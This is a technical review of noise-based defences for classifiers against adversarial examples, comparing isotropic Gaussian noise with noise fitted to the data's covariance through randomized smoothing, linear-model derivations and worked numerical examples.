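# Fitting defensive noise to the training data: does it make classifiers more robust than isotropic noise?

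## Noise as a defence, and the ways data can inform it

Noise-based defences add random numbers to a classifier's inputs or intermediate values so that small, deliberate changes to an input are less likely to change the classifier's answer. The noise is usually Gaussian and the same size in every direction. Some researchers propose fitting it to the data instead, either by adding more noise in directions where the data vary more or by using a different amount for each input. How much this could help depends heavily on what the attacker can do.

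### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) described such inputs for deep networks. They used numerical optimisation to search for the smallest change that would make a network misclassify an image, and they found a hard-to-see change for every image they tried. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images with pixel values from 0 to 1, changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a classifier's accuracy to zero. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. The direction of a change evidently matters far more than its size, and random noise seldom points in a direction that causes an error.

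In their survey of robust training and certification, Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022) define an altered input x′ as an adversarial example for x when the distance between the two is at most some small ε and the model gives them different classes. The choice of distance and ε is called the threat model, and it specifies which changes an attacker may make and how to measure their size. The two most common distances are ℓ∞, the largest change to any single feature, and ℓ2, the straight-line distance. Suppose an image has two pixels, both at 0.50, and ε is 0.1. Under ℓ∞, the attacker may go anywhere in a square around the image, including its corner at (0.60, 0.60). That corner is about 0.14 away in a straight line, so it is out of bounds under ℓ2, and an attacker who brightens both pixels equally has to stop at about (0.57, 0.57). The gap widens with dimension, and for an MNIST image, which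 has 784 pixels, the corner of the ℓ∞ ball is 28 times as far away as the edge of the ℓ2 ball with the same ε.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed why changes too small to notice can add up. Suppose a linear model scores an image by multiplying each of its n pixels by a weight and adding the results, and the weights have average magnitude m. An attacker who moves every pixel by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, shifts the score by εmn. With 784 pixels, weights of magnitude 0.1 and ε of 0.1, the shift is 7.84. If each pixel instead moves up or down at random, most of the moves cancel and the typical shift is only 0.28.

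A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters. A gradient-based attack uses that knowledge to compute how the model's loss responds to each feature, then moves the input in the direction that raises the loss. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues does this in a single step, changing each pixel by ε. In a query-based attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs and uses repeated trials to find which changes bring the model closer to a mistake.

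### Where the noise goes

In noise-augmented training, the defender trains a model on noisy copies of the training data and may then run it without noise. Goodfellow and colleagues expected this to give little protection, because zero-mean noise has no effect on a weighted sum on average, so most noisy copies are no harder for the model than the originals. Their control experiments supported this. Without any defence, a network misclassified 89.4% of MNIST images altered by the gradient sign method. Training with a random shift of plus or minus ε on each pixel gave an error rate of 86.2%, and training with uniform noise between those limits gave 90.4%. Adversarial training, in which the model learns from images altered by the attack, reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

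With prediction-time noise, the defender perturbs the input while the model is in use, usually many times, and takes a vote among the answers. A third option, used in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026), is to inject noise into a hidden layer, where it disturbs the network's intermediate values rather than the pixels.

### Variance, covariance and isotropic noise

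The variance of a feature is its average squared distance from its mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. The covariance of two features measures whether they rise and fall together. For d features, a d × d covariance matrix Σ holds the variances on its diagonal and the covariances everywhere else. Σ fully determines a Gaussian distribution with mean zero.

Isotropic Gaussian noise has covariance matrix Σ = σ²I, where I is the identity matrix, so every feature receives independent noise of standard deviation σ. Anisotropic, or shaped, noise has any other covariance matrix. Suppose two neighbouring pixels each have variance 1 across a dataset and their covariance is 0.8, since neighbouring pixels tend to be bright or dark together. The variance is then 1.8 along the direction in which both brighten and 0.2 along the direction in which one brightens while the other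 darkens. Isotropic noise with σ = 1 has variance 1 in both directions, whereas noise with the data's covariance mostly brightens or darkens the two pixels together.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns prediction-time noise into a defence with a proof. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the version on which later work builds. It begins with any ordinary classifier, the base classifier. The smoothed classifier's answer for an input x is whichever class the base classifier is most likely to give to a noisy copy of x. For a neural network nobody can compute these probabilities exactly, so the procedure estimates them:

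1. Make 100 copies of x, add a fresh draw of isotropic Gaussian noise to each, run them through the base classifier and note the most frequent class.
2. Make 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often that class comes up.
3. Turn the count into a lower bound on the class's true probability p, at 99.9% confidence.
4. Abstain if the bound is no higher than one half. Otherwise return the class, together with a certified radius.

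The certified radius is the ℓ2 distance within which the smoothed answer provably does not change:

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function (CDF), so a standard normal variable falls below Φ⁻¹(p) with probability p. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and the radius R is about 0.64. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, this rules out any successful attack that changes a single pixel by fewer than 163 of its 255 brightness levels, or each of a hundred pixels by 16. If 0.9 is the observed share of votes, 90,000 out of 100,000, the lower bound on p is about 0.897 and the radius falls to 0.63.

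The formula comes from finding the worst case when an attacker shifts x by δ. The defender knows only that the base classifier gives the top class to a share p of the noisy copies around x. Among all classifiers with that property, the one whose top class loses the most votes has a flat decision boundary at right angles to δ, and the top class's share after the shift is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ). In the example, the top class keeps at least 61% of the votes after a shift of length 0.5, and at least half after a shift of 0.64. The argument holds for any base classifier. The result is also tight, meaning that p and σ alone cannot justify a larger region. The region is a ball because the noise has the same variance in every direction. With unequal variances it becomes an ellipsoid, as *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) shows.

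Certifying images with smoothing is slow. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify one image from CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs, and 110 seconds for one from the much larger ImageNet. Smoothing has spread anyway because certified defences with deterministic guarantees scale poorly to large models, as Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) point out in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*.

The certificate holds however the defender trains the base classifier, but the certified radii will be small or nonexistent if that classifier cannot classify noisy images accurately. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained theirs on images with noise of the same σ as in smoothing. *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses* (Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2020) found that noise-augmented training alone gives some robustness to attack, while smoothing without it is not effective. In the control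 runs of 2014, however, training with noise had almost no effect. The size of the noise probably explains much of the difference. In those runs the noise stayed within the attack's per-pixel limit, but in smoothing it is much larger than the attack. An ImageNet input has 150,528 values, so noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 194, whereas the certified changes have a length of about 1.

### What can inform the noise

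A defender who uses non-isotropic noise has to choose its shape. Six sources for that shape appear in the literature, and only some of them are statistics of the data.

| What informs the noise | What the defender needs | A statistic of the data? |
|---|---|---|
| Feature scales | The spread of each feature in the training set | Yes |
| Covariance of the dataset | The spreads, and how features vary together | Yes |
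| The individual input | The input, and a rule or model that assigns it a noise level | Partly: the input is data, but the rule often comes from a model |
| A training loss | Labels, a model and an objective to minimise | No: the result depends on the model and the objective too |
| Examples of the expected perturbation | Clean inputs paired with altered versions | No: these are statistics of the perturbation |
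| What the attacker controls | Knowledge of the system in use | No |

Feature scales matter most when features come in different units. In a loan application, income might vary by 20,000 euros from one applicant to the next and the number of dependants by one. Noise with σ = 0.5 on both would have almost no effect on income but would badly distort the number of dependants. The standard remedy is to divide each feature by its standard deviation and then add isotropic noise. In the original units, this noise is proportional to each feature's spread, so it is already data-aware.

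The dataset's covariance also includes the correlations between features, and noise with a covariance proportional to it is called matched noise. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that the optimal distribution of training perturbations is provably not isotropic. It also reports that the distribution found by an optimisation algorithm resembled an anisotropic Gaussian along the data's principal components, the perpendicular directions that account for successively less of the data's variance. These results make the covariance a reasonable first guess, but they are weaker evidence for matched noise itself, because the algorithm optimised the perturbations rather than copying the covariance.

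Choosing noise for each input is attractive because the σ that gives the largest certified radius varies greatly between images, as Sun and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. Their guarantee holds only within the region around the input where the chosen σ stays constant. Optimizing a training loss can set the noise for a whole dataset or for each input, and Hong and colleagues train neural networks to produce the noise parameters. Parametric and colored noise injection add noise inside a network and learn it during training, and colored noise injection includes correlations between the noise components.

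Preble and colleagues fit their noise to examples of the expected perturbation. They run clean and altered images through a trained network, subtract one set of hidden-layer values from the other, and use the covariance of the differences. The calculation resembles the one for matched noise, but the matrix describes how an attack or a blur changes the hidden-layer values, so someone must first choose which attack or blur to use.

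Threat-aligned noise is based on knowledge of what the attacker controls, and its shape can conflict with the one the data suggests. The loan applicant may be able to misstate an income but not a date of birth that the lender checks, a difference that statistics on past applications would not reveal. If applicants' ages vary widely, matched noise puts much of its variance on age, which the applicant cannot falsify.

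The data can also restrict where the noise lands, for instance through a filter that discards noisy copies that don't look like plausible inputs. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, warn that this can break the certificate. Suppose the filter discards nine copies in ten and one class takes nine-tenths of the survivors. That class then has 0.9 of the vote but only 0.09 of all the noisy copies. With σ = 0.5, the usual formula gives a radius of 0.64, but this radius is not sound in general because the share of survivors changes as the input moves. Their corrected formula counts the discarded copies and gives about 0.25, assuming one rival class takes the rest of the survivors. Filters that keep a convex region, such as the set of images with legal pixel values, do not break the certificate in this way.

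### An equal noise budget

Informed noise can outperform isotropic noise simply because its total variance is larger. The simplest safeguard is to fix the total variance, the sum of the diagonal entries of the covariance matrix. Preble and colleagues do this when they compare noise with a full covariance matrix, noise with only its diagonal, and isotropic noise, rescaling all three to the same average variance per dimension. In the two-pixel example, the total variance is 2 for both kinds of noise, split as 1.8 and 0.2 for informed noise and as 1 and 1 for isotropic noise.

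A poorly chosen isotropic baseline can also spoil the comparison. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier gets right with a radius of at least the stated size. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues found that the best σ for a radius of 0.5 was 0.25, with a certified accuracy of 49%. For a radius of 1.0 the best σ was 0.5, with 37%, and for a radius of 3.0 it was 1.0, with 12%. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 67% to 57% to 44% as σ rose. Shaped noise that beats σ = 1.0 at a radius of 0.5 has therefore beaten only a weak baseline, because σ = 0.25 works better at that radius. A fair test of whether informed noise beats isotropic noise tunes σ for the radius or attack in question and gives the informed noise the same total variance.

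## What the noise covariance does to a linear classifier

For a linear model that chooses between two classes by the sign of its score, simple algebra gives the exact effect of training noise with any covariance. Noise with the same covariance as the data does not change the model's decisions, while isotropic noise makes the model rely less on features that vary little. Which is better depends on what changes the attacker can make to the input.

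### The penalty that training noise adds

Suppose the label y is +1 or −1, the weights form a vector w, and training minimises the squared error (wᵀx − y)². The defender now adds noise ξ to each input, with mean zero and covariance matrix S. The error on a noisy copy is

$$(w^\top x - y)^2 + 2(w^\top x - y)\,w^\top\xi + (w^\top\xi)^2$$

On average over the noise, the middle term is zero and the last is the variance of wᵀξ, which is wᵀSw. Training on noisy copies therefore minimises

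$$(w^\top x - y)^2 + w^\top S w$$

Averaged over the noise, the training error is the error on clean data plus a penalty on the weights. The penalty is largest for weights that point in the directions where the noise is largest. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, derived such a penalty for neural networks, assuming the noise is small, uncorrelated across inputs and of equal variance on each. Lin, Kaushik and colleagues (2022), in *The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation*, give the penalty for any noise covariance. It is exact for a linear model under squared error, however large the noise. With isotropic noise the penalty is σ²‖w‖², and training with noise becomes ridge regression, the standard method of keeping weights small.

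The equivalence assumes fresh noise throughout training. Hagiwara (2022), in *On gradient descent training under data augmentation with on-line noisy copies*, compared fresh noise with noisy copies made once before training. The two had very similar effects when there were more examples than features, but not when there were more features than examples, because the model then fitted the particular noise in the fixed copies.

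Noise at prediction time has no comparable effect on a two-class linear classifier. If the noise is symmetric, wᵀξ is as likely to raise the score as to lower it, so at least half of the noisy copies of x fall on the same side of the boundary as x, and a vote among them returns the original answer. Cohen and colleagues prove this for isotropic Gaussian noise of any σ. They also show that the certified radius of the smoothed classifier equals the distance from x to the boundary, again for any σ, so smoothing measures the model's existing robustness without increasing it. With three or more classes, a vote can change the answer, for instance when x lies in a narrow wedge between the regions of two other classes.

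### Two Gaussian classes

The penalty's effect on the decisions depends on the data. The simplest case has two equally common classes, with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix C. The average of xxᵀ is then C + μμᵀ and the average of yx is μ, so the weights that minimise the penalised error satisfy

$$(C + \mu\mu^\top + S)\,w = \mu$$

The term μμᵀw is a multiple of μ. Moving it to the right-hand side shows that w points in the direction

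$$w \propto (C + S)^{-1}\mu$$

Only the direction of the weight vector matters, since multiplying all the weights by a positive number doesn't change any decision. Without noise, the direction is C⁻¹μ, which is Fisher's linear discriminant. As *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (2020) notes, this is the most accurate classifier possible for these two classes when nobody attacks.

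Matched noise has S = cC for some constant c, so (C + S)⁻¹μ is C⁻¹μ divided by 1 + c and has the same direction. Matching the covariance of the pooled dataset, C + μμᵀ, also preserves this direction. So does training by logistic regression with Gaussian matched noise, because the noisy data are still two Gaussian classes, now with covariance C + S. As c grows, the logistic model becomes less confident, but its boundary does not move.

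Isotropic noise moves the boundary. Along a principal direction in which the data have variance v, noise of variance σ² multiplies the weight by v/(v + σ²), apart from a factor common to all directions. With σ² = 0.25, this multiplier is 0.8 for a direction of variance 1 and less than 0.04 for a direction of variance 0.01.

### A worked example

In a simple example, inputs have two uncorrelated features. The broad feature has variance 1 and class means of plus and minus 1, and the narrow feature has variance 0.01 and class means of plus and minus 0.2. A classifier that uses only the broad feature is correct on 84% of inputs, while one that uses only the narrow feature is correct on 98%, because the narrow feature's means lie two standard deviations from their midpoint rather than one. However, changing the narrow feature by 0.2 is enough to move an average input to that midpoint.

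The defender has a total noise variance of 0.5 to spend. Matched noise puts 0.495 on the broad feature and 0.005 on the narrow one. (Isotropic noise on standardised features would give the same split.) Isotropic noise puts 0.25 on each. The resulting weights are proportional to

- (1, 20) with matched noise, as with no noise at all
- (0.80, 0.77) with isotropic noise.

For any weights, the score wᵀx of an input from the positive class has mean wᵀμ and variance wᵀCw. Accuracy on unaltered inputs is therefore Φ(wᵀμ/√(wᵀCw)), where Φ is the standard normal CDF. This is Φ(5/√5) = 98.7% with matched noise and Φ(0.954/0.804) = 88.2% with isotropic noise.

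An attacker who can move the input an ℓ2 distance ε will move it straight towards the boundary, which lowers the score by ε‖w‖. With the matched weights (1, 20), an attack of ε = 0.3 subtracts 6.0 from an average score of 5, and accuracy falls to 32.6%. With the isotropic weights, the same attack subtracts 0.33 from an average score of 0.95, and accuracy is still 78.0%. The average input is 0.25 from the boundary in the matched case and 0.86 in the isotropic case.

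Suppose the attacker's budget is a Mahalanobis distance, √(δᵀC⁻¹δ) for a change δ, which measures the change relative to the data's spread. Some adversarial training on tabular data uses this measure. A budget of 1 allows a change of 1 in the broad feature but only 0.1 in the narrow one. The worst such change lowers the score by exactly one standard deviation, √(wᵀCw), whatever the weights. Accuracy becomes Φ(2.24 − 1) = 89.2% for matched noise and Φ(1.19 − 1) = 57.4% for isotropic noise, so the order reverses and matched noise gives the higher accuracy.

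Varying the amount of isotropic noise shows how gradual the change is.

| Training noise (total variance) | Narrow weight ÷ broad weight | No attack | ℓ2 attack of 0.3 | Mahalanobis attack of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or matched in any amount | 20 | 98.7% | 32.6% | 89.2% |
| Isotropic, 0.02 | 10.1 | 98.3% | 49.3% | 87.0% |
| Isotropic, 0.1 | 3.5 | 94.6% | 71.7% | 72.7% |
| Isotropic, 0.5 | 0.96 | 88.2% | 78.0% | 57.4% |
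| Isotropic, 2 | 0.40 | 86.0% | 77.5% | 53.1% |

A total variance of 0.5 is close to the best value for isotropic noise against this ℓ2 attack, about 0.6. More noise than that reduces accuracy both with and without the attack.

In the last column, matched noise does better than isotropic noise and exactly as well as no defense. Against a Mahalanobis attack of size r, accuracy is Φ(wᵀμ/√(wᵀCw) − r), so the classifier that is most accurate on clean data is also the most robust to this attack, and it is best left unchanged. Matched noise avoids the harm that isotropic noise does in this setting because it doesn't change the classifier's decisions.

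### Noise in the shape of the attack

The same calculation works for other attackers. Suppose the allowed changes fill an ellipsoid, δᵀM⁻¹δ ≤ r² for some matrix M. The worst of them lowers the score by r√(wᵀMw), so accuracy under attack is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{w^\top\mu - r\sqrt{w^\top M w}}{\sqrt{w^\top C w}}\right)$$

As long as some linear classifier can keep this above one half, the weights that maximise it have the form (C + sM)⁻¹μ, where the number s depends on r. Training with noise of covariance sM gives the same weights. The ideal noise for a linear classifier therefore has the same shape as the attack, so it is isotropic for an ℓ2 attacker and matched for a Mahalanobis attacker. The data's covariance and means affect s, and so the amount of noise, but not its shape. A more flexible model would not do better on these data, because *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal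 Transport* (2019) proves that linear classifiers are optimal for two such Gaussian classes against any closed, convex attack set that is symmetric about zero.

Knowing which features the attacker can change can matter a great deal here. If the attacker can change only the broad feature, by up to 0.3, the undefended classifier still gets 98.2% right, while the one trained with isotropic noise of total variance 0.5 gets 81.3%. The isotropic noise lowers accuracy because it makes the classifier rely less on its best evidence, a feature that this attacker cannot change.

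Neither isotropic nor matched noise fits the ℓ∞ attacker. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) gives the optimal weights as C⁻¹(μ − εz\*), where z\* comes from an optimisation problem. For uncorrelated features, the formula moves each feature's mean towards zero by ε and then applies Fisher's rule. With ε = 0.1, the means in the example shrink from (1, 0.2) to (0.9, 0.1) and the weights become (0.9, 10). Noise with variance 0.11 on the broad feature and 0.01 on the narrow one would produce the same weights. This variance ratio of 11 to 1 lies between 1 to 1 for isotropic noise and 100 to 1 for matched noise. Once ε reaches 0.2, the narrow feature's weight is zero, which no finite noise can achieve.

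If μ lies entirely within directions of equal variance, matched and isotropic noise both leave w pointing along μ, so the choice between them makes no difference. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) covers one such case, in which μ lies in the directions of smallest variance, and proves that the optimal ℓ2-robust classifiers there are linear. The noise's shape matters when μ is spread over directions of unequal variance, as in the worked example.

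Isotropic noise has the right shape for an ℓ2 attacker, but it is an inefficient substitute for the attack. *Gaussian Robust Classification* (2011) shows that, for a given linear classifier and a total variance fixed at β, the worst noise covariance puts all of the variance along w. The penalty wᵀSw is then β‖w‖². Isotropic noise with the same total variance gives only β‖w‖²/d in d dimensions, because only 1/d of its variance lies along w. On MNIST, which has 784 pixels, isotropic noise as long as the attack gives 1/784 of the penalty of noise along w. This fits the weak results of the 2014 control runs.

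### The data's metric and the attacker's

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) uses the same pair of Gaussian classes to explain why adversarial examples exist. In the paper, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and non-robust if an attacker's small changes can destroy or reverse that correlation. The narrow feature in the example is both useful and non-robust. Ordinary training doesn't discourage a classifier from using it, because it improves accuracy.

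To test whether images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that a trained network would assign it to a randomly chosen class, then labelled it with that class. Nearly all the labels look wrong to a person. A new network trained only on these images still classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training, so the small changes must have carried information that holds for real images. This is good evidence that useful, brittle features exist in image data, but it doesn't establish that they lie in the low-variance directions of pixel space, as the narrow feature does. Ilyas and colleagues also acknowledge that some adversarial examples arise in other ways.

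Their Gaussian model learns a mean and a covariance by maximum likelihood, then classifies by the sign of xᵀC⁻¹μ. The learned covariance defines a Mahalanobis distance, which determines how strongly the model responds to a change, while the attacker pays for the change in ℓ2 distance. In their first theorem the attacker maximises the loss minus a penalty on the size of the change, with a constant κ setting the price. If the data have variances v₁ to v_d along their principal directions, the attack raises the loss by

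$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\frac{\kappa v_i}{\kappa v_i - 1}\right)^2 - d$$

where the loss is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the class mean, up to constants. For a fixed total variance, the sum is smallest when all the variances are equal, in other words when the data's metric and the attacker's agree. With κ = 200, the variances in the worked example give an increase of 3.01. Two features of variance 0.505 each, which have the same total, give 0.04. Nearly all of the vulnerability comes from the narrow feature.

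The second theorem describes what robust training learns. The mean stays correct, but the learned covariance becomes

$$C_r = \tfrac{1}{2}C + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}C + \tfrac{1}{4}C^2}$$

where 1/λ is zero when there is no attack. If 1/λ is 0.1, the broad feature's variance rises from 1 to 1.19 and the narrow feature's from 0.01 to 0.137. The classifier treats the narrow feature as far less certain than it is and gives it less weight. Isotropic training noise has a similar effect, since it replaces C by C + σ²I. In both cases the covariance blends with the identity matrix, and the weights turn towards the line that joins the two class means. In the worked example, isotropic noise reduces the angle between the weights and that line from 76 degrees to 33.

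The theorem holds only for small attack budgets and for a slightly relaxed problem, in which the attacker uses one linear rule for all inputs and the budget holds on average. This attacker also lowers the likelihood of an input under its own class by pushing it away from its class mean, which may also push it away from the other class, whereas an attack on accuracy always pushes towards the boundary. The result therefore supports the direction of the effect, more weight on broad features and less on narrow ones, but does not give the exact weights that maximise accuracy under attack.

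### Spectra, missing directions and dropout

When training data are limited, the noise also affects how well the model learns from them. Lin and colleagues show that training with noise of covariance S is equivalent to rescaling the data by S^(−1/2), running ridge regression with a fixed penalty, and undoing the rescaling. The rescaled data have covariance S^(−1/2)CS^(−1/2). The spectrum of this matrix, meaning the variances along its principal directions, governs how well the model generalises. Isotropic noise with variance 0.25 per feature turns the example's variances of 1 and 0.01 into 4 and 0.04, so ridge regression shrinks the narrow feature much more than the broad one. Matched noise makes both variances about 2, so both features shrink equally.

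A flat spectrum of this kind makes it harder to generalise when there are more features than examples, because the important directions then need to stand out. Lin and colleagues find that augmentations which flatten the spectrum often greatly increase the bias of regression models. Classification suffers less, since a prediction can be far from its target value and still have the right sign. They analyse accuracy on new data but not under attack.

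When features outnumber examples, some combinations of features never vary in the training set, and these directions bear more directly on attacks. Hanin and Sun (2020), in *How Data Augmentation affects Optimization for Linear Regression*, point out that gradient descent on clean data never changes the weights in these directions, so those weights keep their random initial values. Isotropic noise adds variance in these directions, and the penalty shrinks the leftover weights. If the noise and the learning rate then both decline on suitable schedules, the model converges to the smallest weights that fit the data, from any starting point. Noise matched to the training set's covariance has zero variance in these directions, so it leaves the initial weights in place. If a pixel is black in every training image, for example, matched noise never brightens it, but an attacker may, and the model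 will respond with whatever weight the pixel had at the start.

Dropout, which sets randomly chosen features to zero during training, is an example of noise that depends on the data. Setting a feature to zero changes it more when its values are large, so features with large values receive more noise. According to *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (Wager, Wang and Liang, 2013), dropout in linear regression is equivalent to ridge regression after dividing each feature by its typical size. In the worked example, dropping each feature one time in five and scaling up the rest adds noise with a total variance of 0.51. The classifier is then 98.6% accurate without an attack and 41.8% accurate under the ℓ2 attack of 0.3. These results are much closer to those for matched noise than to those for isotropic noise.

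In logistic regression, dropout's penalty also depends on the individual input. It hardly penalises a feature that is usually zero but gives confident predictions when present. Wager and colleagues simulated data with 50 informative features, each active 4% of the time, and 1,000 uninformative ones. On test inputs where some informative feature was active, dropout reached 73% accuracy and an ordinary ridge penalty 66%. Over all test inputs, the figures were 55% and 53%. Fitting noise to the data can thus improve accuracy on unaltered inputs by letting the model put large weights on a few features, but those large weights help an ℓ2 attacker.

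### Nonlinear models

A smooth nonlinear model f behaves almost linearly over short distances, so the penalty carries over when the noise is small. Write g for the gradient of f at x and H for its matrix of second derivatives. Expanding f to second order and averaging over the noise gives

$$(f(x) - y)^2 + g^\top S g + (f(x) - y)\,\mathrm{tr}(SH)$$

The middle term replaces wᵀSw and penalises the model for responding to changes in the directions where the noise is large. The last term depends on curvature and can be negative. Bishop shows that, for isotropic noise, this term vanishes to this order at the minimum if the model is flexible enough to output the average label at every x, so a gradient penalty can then replace the noise. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the gradient penalty has an extra factor. For logistic regression, the penalty is ½p(1 − p)wᵀSw, where p is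 the predicted probability, so confident predictions incur almost no penalty.

*Adversarially Robust Training through Structured Gradient Regularization* (2018) bases a defence on this expansion. During training, it generates adversarial perturbations, keeps a running average of their covariance, and uses that matrix as S in a penalty on the gradient of the loss. The method is data-dependent in that it computes gradients at the training inputs, but S is computed from attacks on the model. Other methods, applied inside neural networks, reverse the sign of the penalty and so favour weights that align with the noise covariance.

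On CIFAR-10, the measured correlations between pixels faded much faster with distance in the adversarial perturbations than in the images. The attacks therefore relied mainly on fine detail, such as differences between neighbouring pixels. In the two-pixel example above, the attack would favour the direction with variance 0.2, while matched noise would be concentrated in the direction with variance 1.8. At least for these attacks, real images resemble that example, in which matched noise falls mostly in directions an ℓ2 attacker has little reason to use.

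The experiments compared the structured penalty with the plain one, in which S is the identity matrix. The structured penalty was clearly better against random noise with long-range correlations, measured on the worst of several draws for each image. It was also better when the test noise had the covariance of the CIFAR-10 training images. Its advantage shrank as the correlations became shorter and the test noise approached isotropic noise. The structured penalty appears to have used the same covariance as the test noise in these runs, so the results support fitting S to the threat. The two penalties differed little against ordinary gradient-based attacks. On CIFAR-10, neither approached the white-box accuracy of adversarial training without losing accuracy on unaltered images. Adversarial training also lost considerable accuracy on those images.

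### Where the expansion fails

The second-order formula uses only the slope and curvature at x, so it misses changes in f that are farther away but within reach of the noise. Suppose f is +1 for positive inputs and −1 for negative ones, and x is 0.5 with the label +1. Both the slope and the curvature at x are zero, so the formula predicts no penalty. But Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 crosses the step 16% of the time, with a squared error of 4 each time, so the true penalty is 0.63. ReLU networks, which are piecewise linear, have a milder form of the same problem, because the formula describes only the piece that contains x.

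For logistic regression, Wager and colleagues found the approximation accurate in general, but too high for predictions near 50% and too low for very confident ones. The errors grow with the noise. Suppose the noise gives the score wᵀx a standard deviation of 4. For an input with a score of 0, the approximation gives a penalty of 2.0, while the true value is about 1.06. For an input with a score of 6, which means a confidence of 99.8%, the approximation gives 0.02, while the true value is about 0.17. The approximation therefore misses most of the penalty on confident predictions, where the noise sometimes pushes an input across a distant decision boundary.

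If the model is too rigid to match the average label, or training stops early, f(x) − y does not average to zero and the curvature term remains. Training can then lower the loss by increasing the curvature of f instead of reducing its slope. Bishop notes that the full expression has no lower bound, so minimising it directly is unsafe, and recommends using the gradient penalty alone.

Even an accurate gradient penalty controls the model's behaviour only near the training inputs. An attacker who takes several steps can cross a flat region and reach a steep one. Randomized smoothing is even further from the small-noise setting, because its noise moves an image so far that the slope at the original is a very poor guide to how the base classifier will label noisy copies of it.

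## Choosing the size of the noise

A noise level such as σ = 0.5 means little without the scale of the data. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, it is half a brightness level and has almost no effect. If they run from 0 to 1, it is about 127 levels. Gao and colleagues report that the standard deviation of the pixel values in each colour channel is about 0.20 for CIFAR-10, 0.23 for ImageNet, 0.30 for GTSRB (a set of German traffic signs) and 0.31 for MNIST. Noise with σ = 0.5 is therefore 2.5 standard deviations on CIFAR-10 and 1.6 on MNIST. It moves a CIFAR-10 image a distance of about 28, while a typical image lies only about 11 from a plain picture in the dataset's average colour.

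One ratio of noise to spread is not enough when features have different spreads. In the previous section's two-feature example, σ = 0.5 is half the broad feature's within-class standard deviation but five times the narrow feature's.

### Preprocessing as a choice of noise

If a defender standardises the features before adding isotropic noise, as in the loan example, feature j carries noise of standard deviation σsⱼ in its original units, where sⱼ is the feature's own standard deviation. Whitening goes further and removes the correlations as well, by multiplying the centred data by C^(−1/2), where C is their covariance matrix. Undoing it multiplies the noise by C^(1/2), which turns isotropic noise into noise with covariance

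$$C^{1/2}(\sigma^2 I)\,C^{1/2} = \sigma^2 C$$

A defender who whitens the data and then adds isotropic Gaussian noise is using noise matched to the data, perhaps without meaning to.

Whitening divides by standard deviations, so it is unstable in directions with almost no variance. A common remedy is to first add a small constant η to the variance in every direction. In the original units, the noise then has covariance σ²(C + ηI), the sum of a matched part and an isotropic part. For the two neighbouring pixels with variances of 1.8 and 0.2 along their principal directions, η = 0.1 reduces the ratio of the noise variances from 9 to about 6.

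Some preprocessing changes the size of the noise but barely changes its shape. The three colour channels of CIFAR-10 have standard deviations within 2% of each other, so dividing each channel by its standard deviation is nearly the same as multiplying the whole image by 5. Adding noise with σ = 0.25 after this step is therefore equivalent to adding noise with σ of about 0.05 before it.

Changing the units leaves the attacker's options the same if the threat model gives the budget in the original units, but if an experiment states the budget in the new units, the attacker's ball changes along with the noise. A ball of radius ε in standardised units is an ellipsoid in the original ones, reaching εsⱼ along feature j, and a ball in whitened units is a Mahalanobis ball. The choice of units can decide which noise looks better. In the worked example, isotropic noise did better against the ℓ2 attack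 and matched noise did better against the Mahalanobis one. Units also affect how to read a certificate, since a certified radius of 0.64 in whitened units guarantees an ordinary ℓ2 radius of only 0.064 if the data's smallest standard deviation in any direction is 0.1. Units matter most where features have no common scale, as in records of network traffic.

### When a class disappears

Large noise is useful because it raises the maximum certified radius. With 100,000 noisy copies and 99.9% confidence, the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ, even if the classifier assigns every copy the same class. Certifying a radius of 1 therefore requires σ of at least 0.26.

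The data set a limit from above. Suppose that, along a single feature, one class occupies the interval from −a to a and another class occupies everything outside it. Noisy copies of a point x land inside the interval with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{a - x}{\sigma}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{-a - x}{\sigma}\right)$$

which is largest at the centre, where it equals 2Φ(a/σ) − 1. This falls below one half when Φ(a/σ) is below 0.75, so that a/σ is below 0.674. Once σ exceeds 1.48a, the inner class loses the vote even at its own centre, and the smoothed classifier never returns it.

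As σ grows, the smoothed interval shrinks slowly at first, then quickly. Its half-width is still 0.93a at σ = a, but it falls to 0.74a at σ = 1.25a and 0.48a at σ = 1.4a, and the class disappears at a slightly larger σ.

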